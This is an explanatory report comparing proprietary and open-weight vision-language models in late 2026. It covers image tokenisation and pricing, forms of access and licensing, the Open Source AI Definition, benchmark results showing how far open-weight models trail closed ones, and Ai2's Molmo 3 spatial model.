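# Proprietary and open-weight multimodal models: accuracy, customisation, resource demands and control

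## Closed, open-weight and fully open vision-language models

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a photo of a receipt and the question "What was the total?", it outputs the amount. It can usually also describe a street scene, read values off a chart or find a button on a screenshot. These systems developed from the image-captioning programs of the 2010s and came into wide public use in 2023, when OpenAI added image input to GPT-4, the model ChatGPT then used. In November 2026, Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision tools, listed 97 vision-language models.

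Suppliers of closed (or proprietary) vision-language models keep the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, on their own servers and charge customers for use. Suppliers of open-weight models publish the weights as files that anyone can download, run and alter, under a licence that may set conditions. Roboflow counted 62 closed models and 35 open-weight ones. A much smaller group is fully open, meaning that the suppliers also publish the training data and code.

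### From picture to answer

Most vision-language models with a published design have three parts: a vision encoder, a connecting layer and a language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this design in a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and calls the connecting layer the "merger".

The encoder is a neural network that divides the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. For each patch it computes a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the patch's content. The connecting layer compresses each block of two by two neighbouring vectors into a single vector of the length that the language model uses for a token. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. The language model then processes the image vectors in the same way as those for text, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026)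 describes for the older Qwen2.5-VL. It writes its answer one token at a time, basing each one on the image, the question and the answer so far.

Developers often build vision-language models from an existing vision encoder and language model, which requires the weights of both. Glória-Silva, Cardeira and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *AMALIA-VL*, a model for European Portuguese. They first trained only the layer connecting the two parts, using 500,000 captioned images. They then trained all three parts together on 4.7 million examples of visual tasks such as reading text, counting objects and answering questions about charts. A final stage used 300,000 examples to train the model to favour better answers over worse ones. The largest stage ran on 128 graphics processors, which is a lot of hardware for a university group, even though the group did not have to train the encoder or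 the language model from scratch.

### How many tokens a picture becomes

Suppliers usually bill by the token, and a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so the token count of a picture affects both price and capacity. Alibaba Cloud's *Image and video understanding* gives the rule for several generations of Qwen models, among them the Qwen3.6 series, which includes the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B:

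image tokens = (height × width) / (32 × 32) + 2

Height and width are in pixels, each rounded to the nearest multiple of 32. This multiple is consistent with merging 16-pixel-wide patches in two-by-two blocks. The 2 extra tokens mark the beginning and end of the image.

A screenshot measuring 1,920 × 1,080 pixels has a width that is already a multiple of 32 (60 × 32). Its height is 33.75 × 32, which rounds to 34 × 32, or 1,088 pixels. The image therefore uses 60 × 34 = 2,040 tokens, plus 2, for a total of 2,042. Roboflow lists Qwen3.6 Flash, a closed model in the same series, at $0.19 per million input tokens, so a thousand such screenshots would cost about 39 cents, excluding output. The question adds few tokens. In one of Alibaba Cloud's sample requests, which asks what scene a photo shows, the image accounts for 1,247 of the 1,271 input tokens.

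The software shrinks any picture above a pixel limit, which the customer can change. With the limit in Alibaba Cloud's sample code, a photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels shrinks to 1,856 by 1,376 and becomes 2,496 tokens. In high-resolution mode, it keeps nearly its full size and becomes 11,752 tokens. A customer who needs small print read correctly may therefore have to pay nearly five times as much for the image.

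Models differ in how many tokens they use for the same image. An image of 896 by 896 pixels comes to 786 tokens under Alibaba's formula. Kimi-VL, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses 1,024, according to *VTCBench* (2025). Google's Gemma 3 divides the image into 4,096 patches and averages these into a fixed 256 tokens, each covering a square of 56 by 56 pixels, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Even at the same price per token, an image can therefore cost four times as much on one model as on another, so price lists alone are not enough to compare costs.

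### The ladder of access

"Closed" and "open-weight" are coarse labels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) arranges release options on a scale from models that outsiders cannot use, such as Google's Flamingo, to models whose weights, data and code are free to download. Five levels on that scale are usable for someone who needs to process images.

| Form of access | Who holds the weights | Who sees the images | Who can change the model |
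|---|---|---|---|
| API only | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier |
| API with fine-tuning service | Supplier | Supplier, including the training images | Supplier; the customer within the limits of the service |
| Open weights, third-party host | Host, and anyone who downloads them | Host | Host, and anyone with a copy |
| Open weights, self-hosted | User | User | User |
| Weights, data and code | User | User | User, who can also repeat or alter the original training |

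An API is the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a hosted model, and a customer with only this access knows little about the system behind it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a hidden procedure, which may contain one model or several, along with steps that alter the input beforehand or the output afterwards. The customer also sends its images to the supplier, which may store and process them in different countries. Alibaba Cloud's international service, for example, stores data in Singapore but may process it anywhere in the world outside mainland China, according to the company's *Model list*. Many suppliers sell snapshots, which are dated versions that a customer can request by name. Alibaba Cloud's *Visual understanding models* lists "qwen3.6-plus-2026-04-02" alongside "qwen3.6-plus".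 A snapshot stays fixed for as long as the supplier keeps it running.

Some suppliers also offer fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on examples of one task. In zero-shot use, by contrast, the model gets only instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI's GPT-5 as a model with a fine-tuning service. The customer uploads images with the correct answers, and the supplier trains and runs an adapted version. This version stays on the supplier's machines, so a customer who leaves cannot take it along.

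Customers can use open-weight models without owning a server, because other companies run them for a fee. Roboflow offers 27 of its 35 open-weight models through hosted APIs. Alibaba, which makes its own models, also sells access to competitors' models. Alibaba Cloud's *Text Generation and Visual Understanding* recommends Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for long coding tasks. For privacy, a hosted open-weight model is much like a closed API, since the host receives every image, but a customer who dislikes one host can use the same model through another.

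The host also decides how the model runs. Featherless' *Qwen3.8-27B* (2026) lists a limit of about 32,000 tokens per request for this open-weight Alibaba model, which can handle 262,144. Featherless also quantises the weights, storing each number with fewer bits to save memory, which may reduce accuracy. Customers who use "Qwen3.8-27B" through different hosts may therefore get different answers to the same question, and a test result from one host may not hold at another.

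Self-hosting means running the model on hardware that the user owns or rents. The images stay on machines under the user's control, though on rented machines the provider's security still matters, and the model version changes only when the user changes it. The user can also fine-tune the model freely, for example with LoRA, an inexpensive method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Switching from an API can require fairly little software work. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, publishes instructions for running Qwen3.8-27B so that it accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API. The main costs are hardware and upkeep. The download for this fairly small model is about 52 gigabytes, and the largest open models need far more.

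Fully open models come with their training data and code as well as their weights. Glória-Silva and colleagues promise to release all of this for AMALIA-VL. They also describe a common intermediate case, in which developers publish their image training data but build on a language model whose own training data remain secret. AMALIA-VL partly shares this problem, because many of the questions, answers and captions in its training set were generated with Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, two open-weight families. Users can inspect these examples, but nobody outside Google and Alibaba can trace the data used to train the models that wrote them.

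### Why "open-weight" is not "open source"

News reports and companies often call any downloadable model "open source". The term comes from software. The free software movement of the 1980s and 1990s demanded the right to run, study, change and pass on a program (Young, 2026, *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*). A programmer needs the source code to study and change a program. A trained model has no obvious equivalent of source code, because nobody wrote its weights by hand.

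The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, proposed an answer in 2024 with version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. An open-source AI system must come with four freedoms: to use it for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms real, the developer has to release the following:

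- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system"
- the complete code used to process the data and to train and run the system
- the parameters, which include the weights

The same requirements apply even if a developer claims to offer only "open source weights".

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence that allows commercial use and modification, but the model fails the definition because of its data. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-27B*, a catalogue entry for the same model, lists the size of the training data and how Alibaba collected and labelled them as "Undisclosed". A model can also fail if its licence rules out certain uses or users. In a trial of the definition, volunteers passed five systems, all text-only, including Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and OLMo from the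 Allen Institute for AI. They failed Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral for missing components, unsuitable terms or both.

Developers and campaigners still disagree about how much data a release should contain. The Open Source Initiative's answers to common questions about *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* distinguish four classes of data. Developers must share data that they may legally pass on. If the data are public or for sale, they must explain where to get them. They must describe in detail any data that nobody may share, such as medical records. Critics want the full data in every case because outsiders cannot reproduce the model exactly without them. The Initiative answers that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and keep it out of fields like medicine. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) avoids this dispute by using separate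 terms for systems that meet the Initiative's definition and for "fully open source" systems that release everything.

The distinction between open-weight and fully open models matters more to some users than to others. A shop that wants to sort product photos can run and fine-tune an open-weight model without seeing its training data, but a researcher who wants to know whether the test pictures were in the training set needs more than the weights. The Open Source Initiative argues that open weights limit outsiders to "superficial fine-tuning". That seems too strong, because Glória-Silva and colleagues used open-weight models to produce much of the training material for a new model.

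### The main models of late 2026

The table lists prominent closed and open vision-language models. Sizes, licences and prices come mostly from Roboflow's list of 18 November 2026. The figures for Qwen4-Max come from *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) and a post on the Korean PyTorch user forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). B stands for billion parameters and T for trillion. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, input first and output second. A dash marks a figure missing from these sources.

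| Model | Supplier | Total parameters | Active parameters | Licence or price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight** | | | | |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8T | – | Modified MIT |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 1.05T | 49B | Custom |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | Xiaomi | 1.02T | 42B | MIT |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 816B | 42B | Custom |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 320B | 18B | MIT |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 31B | – | Apache 2.0 |
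| Muse Glimmer 30B | Meta | 29.6B | – | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 27B | 27B | Apache 2.0 |
| **Closed** | | | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | – | $10 / $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | – | – | $8 / $40 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | – | – | $4 / $20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | – | – | $2 / $10 |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 2.4T | 71B | $1.50 / – |
| Muse Ember | Meta | – | – | $0.10 / $0.50 |

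OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard licences with few conditions, while "custom" means the company wrote its own terms.

The gap between total and active parameters comes from a design called mixture-of-experts. Part of such a model is split into many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Mistral Large 4 uses under 5% of its parameters on any one token. According to Hugging Face's *Vision Language Models (Better, faster, stronger)* (2025), a mixture-of-experts model runs faster than an ordinary one of the same size, but the whole model must still be held in memory. Qwen3.8-27B is an ordinary, or dense, model and uses all its parameters for every token.

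Several companies offer both closed and open-weight models. Meta sells Muse Wonder and Muse Ember through an API and has released Muse Spark Open and Muse Glimmer for download. Google does the same with Gemini and Gemma. In August 2026 Alibaba launched the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max and published its weights, a first for the Max line. (Roboflow lists that model as proprietary, so its count of 35 is probably a little low.) In November Alibaba launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, only as a paid service. On 4 December it released the weights of a much smaller relative, as reported in TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). A company that built its product on the Qwen3.8-Max weights can keep using them, but it cannot count on Alibaba releasing the weights of its next flagship.

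### Precision, recall and F1

When each question has exactly one answer, the share of correct answers is enough to compare two models. In many practical tasks, such as extracting details from a document, a model can give wrong answers and also miss right ones. Researchers measure these errors separately, using precision, the share of the model's outputs that are right, and recall, the share of the right answers that the model finds.

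Suppose a stack of receipts contains 10 details that a shop wants to record. The model returns 8, of which 6 are correct. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. F1 combines the two in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so it is hard to score well while neglecting one of them. A very cautious model that returned only one of ten details, and got it right, would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. The ordinary average of those is 55%, but the F1 is only 18%. F1 treats missing and wrong details as equally bad, though in practice they seldom are. A bank, for example, would probably rather have a clerk fill in a missing amount than pay out a wrong one.

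## General image tests: how far open-weight models trail

In 2026, several research groups compared closed and open-weight models on the same pictures and questions. They ran the models zero-shot, so the results show how the models perform without adaptation. The best closed model usually beat the best open-weight one by about 4 to 20 points. The main exceptions were tasks that involved finding things in a picture.

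### School puzzles and trick questions

Huti, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, took 701 multiple-choice questions from exams for children at the end of primary school in Zambia and India. The questions use shapes and almost no words. A child might have to continue a sequence of figures, pick the odd one out, or work out how a folded and punched sheet of paper looks when opened. Three adults answered every question independently and all agreed on 94% of them. The researchers treat that figure as the minimum a model would need to be useful in a classroom.

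Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The researchers had tested 45 models by January 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Flash came first with 78%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 76%. The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, scored 60%. The next open-weight models, GLM-4.6V and Qwen3-VL, reached about 45%.

Kimi K2.5's scores also varied more by question type, with a gap of nearly 35 points between its best and worst, compared with 10 to 25 for many of the leading models. It has about a trillion parameters, far too many to run on a school's own computer, and small open models such as the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 did little better than guessing. Schools that want to run a model locally because of privacy, cost or a poor internet connection therefore cannot achieve the 60%.

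*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from students on a graduate AI course in Lausanne. In October 2025 each student proposed five questions that people find easy but leading chatbots got wrong, and 235 remained after cleaning. A little under half use only text, and 43 are about a picture. The rest require a drawing, and the researchers gave those only to closed models. Each model answered every text and picture question four times.

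On text questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84.0% and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 73.8%, a gap of about 10 points. The gap was 18 points on picture questions, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.9% and the best open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 48.8%. There were so few picture questions that 18 points is only about eight of them, and each of the two scores has a standard error of 6 to 7 points. Gemini's lead is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

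Some closed models did no better than the open ones on pictures. GPT-5.2 scored 50.0% and GPT-5.4 mini 45.3%. A hundred picture questions cost $1.54 on GPT-5.2 and about a tenth as much, $0.16, on Qwen3.5-122B at the rate the university's computing service charges for open models.

Santelmo and colleagues also compared their text results with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten well-known text tests. Open-weight models tended to do worse on the students' questions than closed models with similar index scores. The researchers suggest that developers may have optimised models for the well-known tests. If so, published scores understate how far some open-weight models trail closed ones.

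### Fixed cameras, roofs and repair shops

Puzzle scores are a poor guide to how well a model would interpret warehouse camera footage. *VANTAGE-Bench* (Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open-weight and 5 closed models on eight tasks, mostly with footage from fixed cameras above roads, warehouses and public spaces. The table gives each group's best score on each task. All scores run from 0 to 100, but the tasks use different measures, so scores are comparable within a row but not between rows.

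| Task | Best closed | Best open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Locating all objects of a given type | 81.57 | 86.97 |
| Finding an object from a description | 75.78 | 77.16 |
| Choosing the right point in a picture | 81.90 | 75.62 |
| Answering questions about a video | 78.08 | 71.63 |
| Checking whether an event happened | 82.00 | 73.58 |
| Giving the start and end of an event | 55.71 | 51.90 |
| Describing and timing all events | 37.28 | 32.50 |
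| Tracking one object | 75.99 | 64.66 |

To locate objects, a model outputs the coordinates of a box around each one. A box is correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover, and the score is the F1. In the tracking task, the model is given a box around an object in the first frame and outputs the object's position in later frames. The open-weight lead is clearer on locating objects than on finding a described object, where it is about as large as the statistical uncertainty.

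Six of the nine authors work for NVIDIA, which also makes Cosmos3-Super, the model with the best open-weight scores on locating and tracking. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B also beat every closed model on locating objects, with a score of 85.46, so that result doesn't depend on NVIDIA's models. The tracking result does depend on them, because the best open-weight model from any other company, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored only 44.19, 32 points behind Gemini 3.6 Flash. The tracking videos are computer-generated and come from NVIDIA's own collection. NVIDIA has not published the exact training mix of its Cosmos models, so outsiders can't check how closely it resembles the test.

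Three of the open-weight models share a common base but received increasing amounts of training on physical scenes. From the first to the third, the tracking score rose by 26 points and the score for locating objects by 14, while the score for timing events rose by less than 4. The right training data can apparently close a gap on one task and leave another almost untouched. (Molmo 3, a small open model that leads on spatial tasks, is another example of such specialisation.)

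*REALITYBENCH* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) tests a more clerical kind of work: checking the photos that solar installers and car repairers take of their work and copying out the details. The researchers, from the company Relantic, used 3D software to render 1,378 such photos, so they had an exact record of what each one shows. They asked 26 models whether each photo was adequate proof of the work, and then asked for details such as a serial number, a licence plate or the reading on a tape measure.

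GPT-6 Astra led on judging photos with an F1 of 0.61. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash, scored 0.57, but the difference was not statistically clear. A single human rater scored 0.59. Gemini 3.8 Flash led on details with 0.84, and its lead over the open-weight Gemma 4 31B, which scored 0.79, was statistically clear. Running the whole set cost $30.05 on GPT-6 Astra, $7.16 on Gemini 3.8 Flash, $1.30 on GLM-5.3 Flash and $0.70 on Gemma 4 31B. Kimi K3, one of the 26 models tested, has about 90 times as many parameters as Gemma 4 31B but did not beat the best open-weight score on either task.

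Closed and open-weight models had similar weaknesses. Most of them read printed labels almost perfectly, but on average they read a tape measure to within an eighth of an inch only 11% of the time. The best models did so 36% of the time. Neither kind is accurate enough to take measurements from photos without a person checking them.

### Radiology questions

Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested four closed systems and one open-weight model on 298 radiology questions in Chinese and English (*Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2026). Of the questions, 198 came with a scan or other medical image. Gemini 3 Pro answered 89.9% of all the questions correctly, and Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick answered 72.5%. On the questions with images, Gemini scored 85.9% and Llama 66.2%.

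Most of that gap is between Gemini and the other models. GPT-5.2 scored 71.7% on the image questions and Tencent's Yuanbao 63.6%, and over the full set the researchers found no significant difference between Llama and the three other closed systems. Llama 4 Maverick was already old when tested, so its score is weak evidence of how well the best open-weight models of late 2026 perform.

The researchers also tested the closed and open-weight models under different conditions. They used the closed systems through their public chat websites between December 2025 and January 2026, and added Llama in September 2026 through an API from the hosting company Together AI. A chat website may add instructions or tools, so the comparison is partly between a finished product and a bare model.

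### Roboflow's ranking of November 2026

Academic tests take months to publish, and most of the models above already have successors. Roboflow's *Vision Evals* (2026) is more current. In the edition of 10 November it ranked 68 models on five tasks:

- **Object detection:** draw a labelled box around each object. The measure, mean average precision, rewards a model for finding more of the objects and for drawing fewer wrong boxes. A box has to overlap the true one by half, as in VANTAGE-Bench.
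- **Counting:** give the exact number of some item in the picture.
- **Identification:** name a specific thing from how it looks.
- **OCR (optical character recognition):** read text, from single values to full transcriptions. Software compares the output with the correct text.
- **Reasoning:** combine several facts in the picture. One question shows five numbered pipes and asks how many would have to move to put them in ascending order.

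The overall score is the unweighted average of the five task scores. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 89.4%, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 87.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 86.5%. By 19 November, Gemini 4 Neon had taken the lead with 91.0% (Roboflow, 2026). The best open-weight model in the 10 November edition was Qwen3.8 27B with 69.5%, averaged over only four tasks because it had no OCR result yet.

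The table compares Qwen3.8 27B with the leader and with Muse Ember, Meta's cheap closed model. Qwen's task scores come from Roboflow (2026).

| | Gemini 4 Carbon (closed) | Muse Ember (closed) | Qwen3.8 27B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 84.5 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| Counting | 90.1 | 79.7 | 64.9 |
| Identification | 93.8 | 91.7 | 85.4 |
| OCR | 87.2 | 69.5 | – |
| Reasoning | 91.4 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
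| Overall | 89.4 | 76.6 | 69.5 |
| Average without OCR | 90.0 | 78.4 | 69.5 |
| Cost per request | $0.0061 | $0.0009 | about $0.0009 |
| Time per request | 8.7 s | 6.1 s | 18.0 s |

On the four tasks used to test all three models, Qwen3.8 27B scores about 20 points below the leader and 9 below Muse Ember. Qwen3.8 27B and Muse Ember each cost about 90 cents per thousand requests, but Muse Ember answers in a third of the time. Qwen3.8 27B is slightly ahead only on object detection. Muse Ember is the better buy for a customer who just wants cheap answers about pictures. A customer would need another reason to choose Qwen3.8 27B, such as keeping the images in-house or fine-tuning the model.

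Roboflow estimates costs by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by that model's published price. It ran Qwen3.8 27B on its own machines, so the $0.0009 does not include the price of the hardware, and response times would differ on faster or slower graphics processors.

Roboflow has a commercial interest in the results because it sells access to many of the models it ranks. It earns money from both closed and open-weight models, so this interest doesn't obviously favour either.

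Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash decides whether each answer on counting, identification and reasoning is correct, and it may favour Google's own models, which take the first two places. Favouritism is unlikely to explain much of their lead, because Gemini 4 Carbon also ranks first on OCR and a close second on object detection, where no model acts as judge. Santelmo and colleagues, who used Gemini 3 Flash to grade answers, checked a sample by hand and found no substantial bias towards Google's models.

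The performance of the largest open-weight models is less certain. Qwen3.8 27B was the best open-weight model tested, so larger ones such as Kimi K3 either scored lower or were not tested. Amazon's Ergo was not tested, because its weights came out only on 1 December. The older Kimi K2.6 scored 52.8% with its thinking mode off.

Roboflow (2026) describes Qwen3.8 Max as open-weight and gives it 79.3%, which would halve open-weight models' gap to the leader, but Roboflow's *Qwen3.7 Plus vs Qwen3.8 Max* (2026) lists it as closed. According to Qwen, the hosted Qwen3.8-Max adds vision input, among other features, to the downloadable version. The 79.3% therefore belongs to a paid service, and "closed" seems to be the right label for image tests. Perrault and colleagues also treated it as closed, naming Gemma 4 31B the best open-weight model on details although Qwen3.8 Max scored higher, with 0.82.

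### Is the lag longer for images?

A gap in points is hard to interpret, because 20 points may represent a few months of progress or several years. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher and writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures the gap in days. He takes an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. The lag is the time between the two releases. It can also be measured up to the present day, and then it grows until a better open-weight model appears.

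Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, with 337 points on the index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days before 3 December. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship models had similar lags at release: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. The gap between the laboratories may be larger, because companies often have stronger models they have not released.

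Raschka's method can also give a rough estimate of the lag on Roboflow's ranking, which tests vision, unlike his general index. Claude Fable 5 is one of only two models with a perfect score on identification, and both average more than 71%, with or without OCR. According to Raschka's figures, Fable 5 was released no later than 9 June. Qwen3.8 27B still scored lower on 10 November, at 69.5%, so it was at least 154 days behind. On the general index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 70 days behind that day.

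In two of the academic tests, open-weight models trailed proprietary ones by more on images than on text. On Blind-Spots-Bench, the gap was 10 points on text and 18 on images. In the radiology study, Llama trailed Gemini by 13 points on text questions and 20 on questions with images.

Part of the reason is that some of the strongest open-weight models can't take images, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model on the students' text questions. But this doesn't explain everything, because the best text score among open-weight models that do accept images was 71.1%, only 13 points behind GPT-5.5.

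Other evidence suggests a shorter lag. Qwen3.8 27B is a fairly small model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro might do much better on Roboflow's tasks. Open-weight models had no lag on locating objects in VANTAGE-Bench. In August, Qwen3.8-Max debuted second in Vision Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers about a picture. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports a rating of 1,301 for the model, against 1,315 for Claude Fable 5. Under the usual formula for such ratings, Qwen3.8-Max would win about 48% of direct comparisons with Claude Fable 5. This was the hosted version, so the result shows how close Alibaba is to the frontier but not how well downloadable models perform.

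Open-weight vision models probably trail proprietary ones by more than the three months that Raschka finds in general, perhaps by five or six. That estimate is based mostly on one ranking and would change if a very large open-weight model did well on it.

### Leaked questions, settings and averages

All these scores may be too high if the models saw the questions during training and memorised the answers. The risk is greatest in the radiology study, which used published material such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Huti and colleagues keep their images and answers private for this reason, but the exams date from 2014 to 2024 and copies may be online. Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to its supplier, which researchers can avoid with an open-weight model by running the test on their own machines.

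Settings can change a score as much as the choice of model. On Roboflow's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), the reasoning part of Vision Evals and unrelated to the school test of the same name, Kimi K2.6 scored 39.1% with its thinking mode off and 58.9% with it on. The main ranking uses the lower setting, which means no thinking for Kimi models but at least a little for Meta's Muse models, where thinking can't be turned off. The ranking therefore understates what some open-weight models can do, although thinking makes them much slower. Kimi K2.6 took 3 seconds per question without thinking and 111 with it.

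Qwen3.8 27B's reasoning score had a similar jump, from 31.8% in August, according to Roboflow's *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.8 Max* (2026), to 62.0% in November. Roboflow had replaced the test in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The average time per request also rose from 7 to 18 seconds, and Roboflow ran the November test with thinking on, so more thinking probably accounts for part of the improvement.

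The format of a model's answers also affects its score. In VANTAGE-Bench, NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2-32B scored 4.35 on locating objects, while the 8-billion-parameter version scored 83.88. Bhat and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's output format, not its visual ability. On Roboflow's reasoning questions, one model scored 88.1% according to the judge but 32.0% when its answers had to match the expected text exactly. The exact-match score may matter more to a company that feeds the answers straight into other software.

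Roboflow's average gives each task equal weight, but the tasks differ in size. Identification scores move in steps of about 3 points, which implies only 32 questions, while the reasoning scores imply about 150. One identification question therefore affects the average almost five times as much as one reasoning question. Most models also do well on identification, so the task raises their averages without separating them much.

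For a shop that counts stock, Qwen3.8 27B's rank on counting, 37th of 69 models, is more relevant than its overall rank of 28th. Even the score for a single task can be too broad. Cosmos3-Super scored 40.61 on describing events in warehouse videos but 8.35 on the same task with traffic videos. Because all these tests are zero-shot, they can't be used to predict how models will rank after fine-tuning, which mattered most to the companies in the bank-cheque and DoorDash cases.

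## Molmo 3: a small open model that leads on spatial tasks

In VANTAGE-Bench, open-weight models did best on tasks that involved locating objects. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has taken this specialisation much further with Molmo 3, which it released on 3 December 2026 in versions of 4 and 8 billion parameters. On Ai2's own tests, both versions judge depth and distance far more accurately than Gemini 4 Argon. Even the larger version has less than a third of the parameters of the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B.

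Ai2 is a non-profit research institute in Seattle that Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up in 2014. It released the first Molmo in September 2024 and Molmo 2, which added video, in December 2025. Molmo 3 keeps Molmo 2's general image and video abilities and adds 3D perception, according to the institute's announcement, *Molmo 3* (Wiggers, 2026).

*8B模型，11项视觉能力超GPT-6 Astra，化身看猫神器* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes an Ai2 demonstration that uses a photo of three cats. The model estimated that the cat on the floor was 3.2 metres from the camera, the one on the climbing frame 3.5 metres and the one on the bed 5.7 metres. In another demonstration, it received three views of a room, marked a grey cat in two of them and answered "not visible" for the third, where something blocked the view. The model can also estimate which way a wall or floor faces,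 outline objects and draw 3D boxes around them. Ai2 hopes developers will use it in robotics, augmented reality and 3D reconstruction.

Molmo 3 has modest hardware needs. Ai2 recommends a GPU with at least 16 GB of memory for the 4B version and 24 GB for the 8B version, and more for long videos or many images.

### Pointing without written coordinates

Most vision-language models give a location by writing its coordinates as text. Molmo 3 instead has dedicated output heads, according to Local Model Watch's *Ai2、3D理解・グラウンディング特化のオープンVLM「Molmo 3」を公開* (2026), a page from a Japanese site about downloadable models. An output head is the small final part of a network that turns its internal vectors into a result. The usual head picks the next token of text, and Molmo 3 adds one head for points and another for segmentation, which means marking the exact area an object covers.

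Ai2 had already published a pointing method of this kind in March 2026. Clark, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoPoint Better Pointing for VLMs with Grounding Tokens*, describe it for a successor to Molmo 2, and Molmo 3 probably works in much the same way. To mark a point, the model outputs three special tokens in a row:

1. The first token selects a region of 28 by 28 pixels. The software computes a vector *q* from the model's internal state at this token, and a vector *k* for each region of the picture. Each region's score is (*q* · *k*) / √512, where 512 is the length of the vectors, and the model selects the region with the highest score.
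2. The second token selects one of the four patches of 14 by 14 pixels that make up the region. The scoring is similar but uses vectors directly from the vision encoder, which contain finer detail.
3. The third token selects one of nine positions in a three-by-three grid within the patch, so the result is precise to about 4.7 pixels.

Writing a point's coordinates as text takes eight tokens, while this method takes three, so marking 20 sheep would take 60 tokens instead of 160, not counting labels. The model can also choose "no more points" instead of a region. Without that option, it sometimes marked far too many.

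With this method, the model doesn't have to learn a coordinate system. To point to a sheep it has already recognised, it only has to produce a vector that matches the one for the sheep's region. On PointBench, a test of pointing in photos, the 8-billion-parameter MolmoPoint scored 70.7%, compared with 68.7% for Molmo 2 and 89.1% for people. On screenshots of software, a version with the special tokens scored more than 5 points higher than one that wrote coordinates. These gains are useful but much smaller than Molmo 3's leads on depth and distance, so the output heads are probably not the main reason for those leads.

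### Training on checked geometry

Web captions seldom include distances, so a model trained mainly on captions has few examples from which to learn to judge distance. Images with 3D labels exist, but most show rooms or streets seen from a car, and each collection has its own format. Ai2 therefore built 11 new training datasets, which 智东西 describes in some detail.

Ai2 took its data on depth, surface direction and matching points across views from more than 30 sources, many of them noisy or incomplete. It checked the labels point by point, comparing the depth of neighbouring points, other views of the same scene and the results of different estimation programs, and kept only the reliable labels. To test the effect of this filtering, Ai2 trained one 4B model on the checked labels and another on a mix that included poor ones. The first scored 73.7 on a test of surface direction, 7.1 points more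 than the second.

Another dataset contains questions about space, such as how far apart two objects are. Software calculates the answer from a 3D model of the scene, and a language model only words the question. Ai2 merged 6.02 million of these question-answer pairs into 2.6 million training examples, so that the vision encoder processes each set of pictures once for several questions. In a short trial with the same number of training steps, the merged examples raised the average score on seven spatial tests from 56.0 to 58.3.

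The third kind of data shows how to use objects. For a task like cleaning a toilet, a label marks where to hold the brush and which way to move it. A language model wrote the steps, and 552 people marked about 141,000 points. Ai2's model scored 74.0 on the direction of movement after training on the human marks, compared with 50.5 after training on marks produced by a model.

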